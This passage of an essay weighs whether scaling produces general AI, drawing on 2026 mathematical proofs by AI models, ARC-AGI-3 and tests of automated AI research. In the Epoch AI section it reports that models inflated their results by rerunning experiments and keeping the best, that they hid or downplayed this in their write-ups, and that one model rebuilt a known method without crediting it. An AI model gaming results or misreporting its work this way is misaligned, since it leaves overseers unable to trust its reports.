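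Leading models train on trillions of tokens. A person who hears 30,000 words a day for 30 years hears about 330 million, and 3 trillion tokens would be about 9,000 times as many. Whether Astra does better than most people on Chollet's ratio therefore depends on what the denominator includes. Astra is ahead if only the actions taken in the game count, but far behind if its training counts as well.

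Amodei tries to explain this gap by comparing training with evolution. In the interview with Patel, he places pretraining somewhere between evolution and a person's long-term learning, and learning from the input somewhere between long-term and short-term learning. A network starts with random weights, whereas a newborn's brain already has regions connected to particular senses and muscles.

The comparison is reasonable, but the human genome holds only about 750 megabytes of information, while GPT-3's weights take up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each. Evolution could have passed on a good way of learning and a useful initial layout, but far less knowledge than pretraining stores. People still seem to learn more from each sentence than networks do, and nobody has shown why.

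Bouchard (2025), in *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, argues that this inefficiency rules out general AI in the near future. AlphaStar, a DeepMind program for the strategy game StarCraft II, reached the level of top players after the equivalent of 60,000 years of play against itself. Even someone who played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35 would have played for only 23 years, so people learn the game more than 2,500 times faster. Bouchard adds that many skills, such as psychotherapy, private negotiation and the use of rare machinery, leave few records to train on.

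The argument about scarce records is stronger. AlphaStar had to learn everything from one game, while a pretrained model can start a new game with much relevant knowledge, and Astra's results show how much this helps. Bouchard also wrote that language models had never produced a correct new idea in any academic field. Their mathematical discoveries in 2026 have disproved this. But efficient learning within a ten-minute game does not show that a model could learn psychotherapy from a handful of sessions.

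### Whether a general system must keep learning

Developers normally fix a language model's weights before release, so what it learns in one conversation does not carry over to the next. Bouchard calls the result frozen skills and mentions a theory among StarCraft players that AlphaStar's win rate stopped rising because its opponents kept learning how to beat it. In *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet describes a trained network as a static, backward-looking database. On this view, general intelligence requires continual learning, in which a system keeps improving from experience for as long as people use it.

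Amodei puts more weight on what models can learn within a long input, which can run to a million tokens. That is roughly 750,000 words, or what a person would hear in 25 days at 30,000 words a day. An agent can also save what it learns to files. Frieder's system records confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable programs, and consults them when the original input is no longer available.

A new employee could do a lot with 25 days of perfect memory and a good notebook. But some knowledge takes years to build up and is hard to write down, such as a doctor's sense that a patient is sicker than the test results suggest. Notes also take up limited space in the input, while practice changes a person's brain without taking up attention later.

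ARC-AGI-3 can't settle the dispute because its games are too short. Participants attempted about nine in a 90-minute session, so each took around ten minutes. A test of continual learning would have to last weeks and compare an agent that relies on notes with one whose weights change, on work where early mistakes could inform later decisions.

### The "broader narrow intelligence" objection

In May 2026, Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, argued that scale turns narrow intelligence only into "broader narrow intelligence". A larger model covers more of the tasks it has implicitly trained for, but it remains a fixed system that depends on human choices. Kriuk says that anything bridging the gap between narrow and general AI needs three properties:

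- coverage, the ability to handle a wide variety of tasks, including ones it was not explicitly trained for;
- autonomy of adaptation, the ability to take on a new task without someone redesigning or retuning it;
- structural adaptation, the ability to change its own design to suit the problem.

Kriuk grants that scale has greatly improved coverage. On autonomy, Kriuk sees partial progress, because people still choose the prompt or fine-tuning method. The ARC-AGI-3 results cast doubt on that assessment. Nobody retuned Astra for each game, and it had to work out the goals as well as the rules. Kriuk is right that people are still involved, since they chose the setup, and that choice changed the score by 37 points. But they used the same setup for every game, whereas a narrow system needs new engineering for each job. The setup also kept the model's reasoning, and doing so is useful for almost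 any long task.

Kriuk is right that a transformer cannot change its structure when a problem suits a decision tree, a simple program that works through a series of yes-or-no questions. But it can write a decision tree and run it, much as Astra wrote a maze solver. If a fixed structure with uneven abilities made a system narrow, people would be narrow too. They do not rebuild their brains to suit a problem, and Chollet pointed out that they are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map but do worse than a very simple rule when asked for the longest route.

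Kriuk also observes that far more people build and run a leading model in 2026 than worked on a narrow one in 2016. But one model now does work that would once have needed thousands of separate systems, so the human effort per task has probably fallen sharply.

"Broader narrow intelligence" describes pretraining alone quite well, based on the evidence from ARC-AGI-1, but it fits the systems of late 2026 badly, at least in closed games with fixed rules. A fairer test of the claim would use problems where nobody has decided in advance what counts as a solution. According to Faisal, ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas, not only the application of known ones.

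## Mathematics and research done by AI in 2026

In 2026 language models proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, but they did poorly when researchers asked them to invent a better way of training language models. Nobody knew the answers to these problems in advance, so the models could not have memorised them. The successes are therefore stronger evidence of general ability than exam scores are, although people, software and large numbers of attempts all contributed.

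### An algorithm found without human input

3-SAT is the problem of finding out whether a set of on-off switches can be set to meet every condition in a list, where each condition involves three switches. One condition might be that switch 1 is on, switch 2 is off, or switch 5 is on. With n switches there are 2ⁿ settings to try, which is about a thousand for 10 switches and a million for 20.

Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that no algorithm can avoid this kind of growth. Under their Exponential Time Hypothesis, for some fixed number δ above zero, every algorithm needs at least 2^(δn) steps on the hardest lists. Computer scientists used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard. More than 800 papers assume it or something stronger, according to a count reported in Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI*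 (2026).

The hypothesis is false. Anthropic (2026), in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, presented an algorithm that takes

2^O(n × log log n / √log n)

steps, where O allows for a constant multiplier. Ignoring the constant and taking logarithms to base 2, the fraction log log n / √log n is 1 for 65,536 switches, 0.75 for 2⁶⁴ switches and 0.5 for 2²⁵⁶. It falls very slowly, so the algorithm is of no practical use. But it does fall towards zero, and so it eventually drops below any δ.

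An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October, writing 14 million tokens with no human input. That is roughly 10 million words, or about what a person hears in a year. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation.

Hundreds of papers assumed that no such algorithm existed, so recall would have misled the model about the result. It may well have recalled the tools it used, since the paper's 92 references range from earlier work on 3-SAT to the octonions, an eight-dimensional number system. But people also do most mathematics by combining known tools for a new purpose. According to Novaknown, an OpenAI model found an algorithm with the same running time on the same day. This makes luck an unlikely explanation, though the two models were presumably trained on the same literature and may have reached the result in the same way.

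### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread. A formula called the logarithmic integral estimates how many primes lie below a number x. If the hypothesis holds, then for every x above 2,657 the estimate is wrong by less than

√x × ln x / 8π

For x = 10¹² this limit is about 1.1 million. The true count is 37,607,912,018, and the estimate is about 38,000 too high. Checking individual cases cannot prove the hypothesis, because it covers every x.

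On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with Claude. By his account, he had already combined two very different ideas in a simpler version of the problem. He said he guided the work towards a similar situation in the full problem, and that Claude then got ahead of him.

The proof derives from a method that Sergei Stepanov used on a related problem about equations. A polynomial of degree d has at most d roots, counting a root where it vanishes m times as m roots. Stepanov built a polynomial that vanished many times at every solution of the equation he was studying. If such a polynomial has degree 100 and vanishes 10 times at each solution, the equation has at most 10 solutions.

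Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of vanishing several times, because that would require something like differentiating a whole number. Claude proposed a long chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another, with each lift imitating one more order of vanishing. For a sum over primes and their powers up to X, it suggested a chain of √X lifts. Alpöge said this step would astonish other mathematicians the most.

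Claude had certainly read about Stepanov's method and theta lifts, but it still had to see that one could replace part of the other, and then keep an enormous argument consistent. GPT-3, by contrast, often failed to carry a 1 in arithmetic. Claude's proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks that is probably more Lean than people have ever written. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran the proof through two independently written checkers, one of which went through 1,484,729 declarations and found no errors.

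A 76,000-line version followed within five days. Mathematicians were still working out how to explain the proof to one another. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide with help from three AI systems. Its 22 November draft still lacked proofs in ordinary mathematical prose for thirteen statements.

### How much the mathematician mattered

Anthropic described an earlier attempt by Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis in August 2026. Claude went through about 650 failed ideas and used about 60 subagents, which are copies of the model working on parts of the problem. People encouraged it to keep going. It didn't prove the hypothesis, which concerns the zeros of the zeta function, but it did find a new result about those zeros.

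The attempt that succeeded three months later could build on Alpöge's toy problem. Anthropic's models also improved during those months, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference was due to him. But he also worked on several of the year's other well-known results. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* recounts how he used Claude Fable 5 in July to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which is about when a set of polynomial formulas can be run backwards. According to Quanta Magazine, he announced in August that the six-dimensional sphere has a "complex structure", with a paper written using Claude. On the day he announced the Riemann proof, he and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University released a new result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

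Either Alpöge is unusually good at directing these models or he had unusually good access to them, and probably both. The 3-SAT result is therefore better evidence of what a model can do alone. The Riemann proof shows how far a model can take an idea once an expert has suggested a promising direction.

The Jacobian result came from Fable 5, a general-purpose model. By contrast, Anthropic describes the model that solved 3-SAT only as an internal research model, so outsiders can't rule out that it had special training in mathematics. The results all depend on reasoning with "all" and "some", and in 2017 Constantin doubted that networks could learn this. The ability is broad, at least within mathematics, since the results cover number theory, geometry, fluid flow and algorithms.

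### Asking models to invent a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI of whether models can do a whole research project in machine learning. Epoch AI gave 3,000 GPU-hours each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, and asked them to devise a new post-training technique that beat a strong existing method. It compared their results with SDPO, a technique people had recently invented in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

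Sol's technique achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's improvement by a generous measure, but it also slowed training. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar amounts of time, the figure fell to 15 per cent. If SDPO had raised a score from 50 to 60, Sol's technique would have raised it to 51.5. Even that gain seems to have come from methods Sol already knew. In the full report, which has the same title, Owen (2026) puts Fable 5's share at 2 per cent, effectively no improvement.

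Both models made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best. If a useless method's scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average, which looks like progress. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left its repeats out of its write-up.

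Newer models did better, but their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning it. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but gave up after several bad experiments. None of the models matched the original, even when the researchers supplied the paper. The models therefore struggled to make a known idea work as well as to come up with it.

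The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because Epoch AI chose SDPO after it had succeeded, and most human ideas for training methods also fail. A fairer test would give several human teams the same 3,000 hours and count all of their attempts. The comparison also covers only one task. Still, a human researcher who had the paper would be expected to reproduce its main result, so these limitations do not easily explain the models' failure to do so.

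Kirgis and colleagues reached a similar result in July 2026, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave well-resourced agents the central questions of two good papers that were not yet public, then asked the papers' authors to judge the results. The agents did all of the engineering, but the authors rejected both pieces of work. Two cases are a very small sample, and authors may be hard on a rival answer to their own question. But the usual alternative is to submit AI-written papers to conferences, where reviewers are erratic and an acceptance can be reported without mentioning how many other papers were rejected. This method avoids that weakness.

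Agents find AI research easier when a single number measures their progress. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had agents work on a contest to train a small language model of 124 million weights to a fixed loss in as few steps as possible. They started from a method that takes 3,290 steps and knew only that a better one existed. Their most useful changes were to the optimiser, the part of the program that decides how far each update moves the weights. Epoch AI's test also had a score, but the agents first had to invent a method worth scoring.

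### Agents at work inside the companies

OpenAI measures how often its agents finish the research tasks that its own staff give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, compares March with October. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimates:

| Time the task would take a person | Finished without help, March | Finished without help, October |
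|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Between August and mid-October, the agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 per cent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. Both jobs are in the same company and involve reading and understanding code.

At a success rate of 46 per cent per task, agents working without human help would complete a project of five such tasks only about 2 per cent of the time, assuming the tasks are independent. If a person did the failed tasks, the agents would still do nearly half the work. This may be why they are useful to OpenAI's researchers but fail at whole projects.

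OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed what they delegate. This could greatly change the overall success rate even if the agents did not improve. For example, if agents consistently succeeded at 80 per cent of monitoring jobs and 20 per cent of coding jobs, increasing monitoring from 10 to 45 per cent of the delegated work would raise the overall success rate from 26 to 47 per cent. Researchers may equally have started to delegate harder jobs, in which case the figures understate the agents' progress.

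A randomised experiment avoids this problem. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, randomly assigned participants either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and had them all try to make the same training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to get as far as the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is good evidence of progress from one model to the next, though the task again had a clear number to improve, and a person was in charge throughout.

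In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on a range of office jobs that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent on the graders' criteria. A month later, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models, including the two newest, met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. A narrow system would have scored close to zero on most of these jobs. The models can attempt all of them, but a manager would still have to correct the results.

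OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to OpenAI, people still set priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. The agents in Epoch AI's test and in Kirgis's had to do both themselves.

### Why mathematics came first

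Much of the gap between mathematics and AI research probably comes from how easily each can be checked. Suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts at a hard problem and each has a one in a thousand chance of being right, so about 10 are right. A proof checker rejects all the others and the problem is solved. Suppose instead that there is no such checker and a reviewer approves every correct attempt but also 1 per cent of the wrong ones. The reviewer approves about 110 attempts, of which about 100 are wrong. The model is equally good in both cases, but in the second an approved answer has only a 9 per cent chance of being right.

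Lean confirms only that the steps lead to the theorem as written in the file. A person still has to read the statement and check that it is the intended one. For the Riemann hypothesis, that means reading five theorems instead of 17 million lines.

OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September after a great many attempts by about 10,000 agents, which worked for 88 hours. If all of them ran the whole time, that is a century of work for a single agent. They also had human research to build on. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) traces the related work by Buckmaster and Alpöge to a programme begun by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. In *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?*, Awan (2026) asks how much of such a result counts as an AI discovery.

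A checker can also help during training. A proof that passes earns a reward that is almost impossible to fake, so developers can give a model unlimited practice at mathematics. They have no equally good way to reward sound judgement about which experiment to run next. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for decades, made the same distinction. He wrote that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", in a comment quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He added that improving AI is something you can test. That is true of shortening a training run, but the Epoch AI result suggests that it is less true of finding a new method, where a lucky run can mislead the model or its reader.

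Public reports also mostly cover successes. Anthropic's account of 650 failed ideas is unusual, and no company has published a list of all the open problems its models have tried. Models that solved five famous problems would be remarkable whether they had tried 20 or 2,000, but five out of 2,000 would give a forecaster much less reason to expect them to solve the next one.

### How much of the credit belongs to scale

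Defenders of the scaling hypothesis can fairly count some of these factors as forms of scale. Running 10,000 agents and writing 14 million tokens of reasoning both use more compute, and Amodei counts reward training as part of his original hypothesis. Alpöge's toy problem and the Lean language are not forms of scale. People built Lean and its library of existing mathematics over more than a decade, and without them nobody could have checked a 17-million-line argument.

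A researcher could separate the contributions by running the same problems with the same checker and the same number of agents, but with smaller models or ones that had less reward training. No company has published such a comparison, and outsiders can't reconstruct one because Anthropic and OpenAI don't disclose how many weights these models have, how much text they learned from or how many operations their training took. GPT-3's published size and amount of training text imply about 3 × 10²³ operations. The published figures for the 2026 models, such as the 14 million tokens and the 88 hours, describe their use rather than their training. So nobody outside the companies can place the Riemann proof on a scaling curve, and the claim that bigger training runs produced it is plausible but untested.

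### How the forecasts fared

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scholarly society, published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. Seventy-six per cent thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence.

The events of 2026 don't settle whether the survey's respondents were right. The survey asked about "current" approaches when reward training for reasoning was only just becoming common, and it did not ask respondents to specify what they meant or by when. Those who meant larger pretraining runs can point to GPT-4.5 and claim they were correct, but any who meant that nothing recognisably like a language model would soon do original mathematics were wrong.

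In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the AI writer Benjamin Todd reviewed 18 months of forecasts that gave dates and numbers. Members of the public and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd was more optimistic than most, but he predicted that models would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and they had reached 94 per cent by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, but by Todd's count the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

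The Riemann hypothesis caught people out even more. Yudkowsky noted that a week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a proof in 2035.

This record is a good reason to distrust confident predictions that progress is about to stop, and to give some weight to the company leaders, who came closest despite their interest in optimism. It is weaker evidence about generality, because benchmark scores and revenue measure how fast models improve and how useful they are, and a collection of very good narrow skills could raise both. Forecasters did badly on mathematics in particular, where checkers gave models an advantage that older trends did not reflect. A forecaster who now raises every estimate by the same amount may overestimate progress on work that is hard to check.

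Few sceptics still argue that networks cannot produce new ideas. Marcus instead expects the newest models to struggle with open-ended tasks, and Sutskever complains that models generalise much worse than people do. Owen and Bye wrote in October that "AI is far from automating AI R&D", but also that progress had been exceptionally fast and that recent models did far better than those of a year earlier would have. They plan to repeat the test with more recent papers, which will show whether newer models can match a human method they have never read about.
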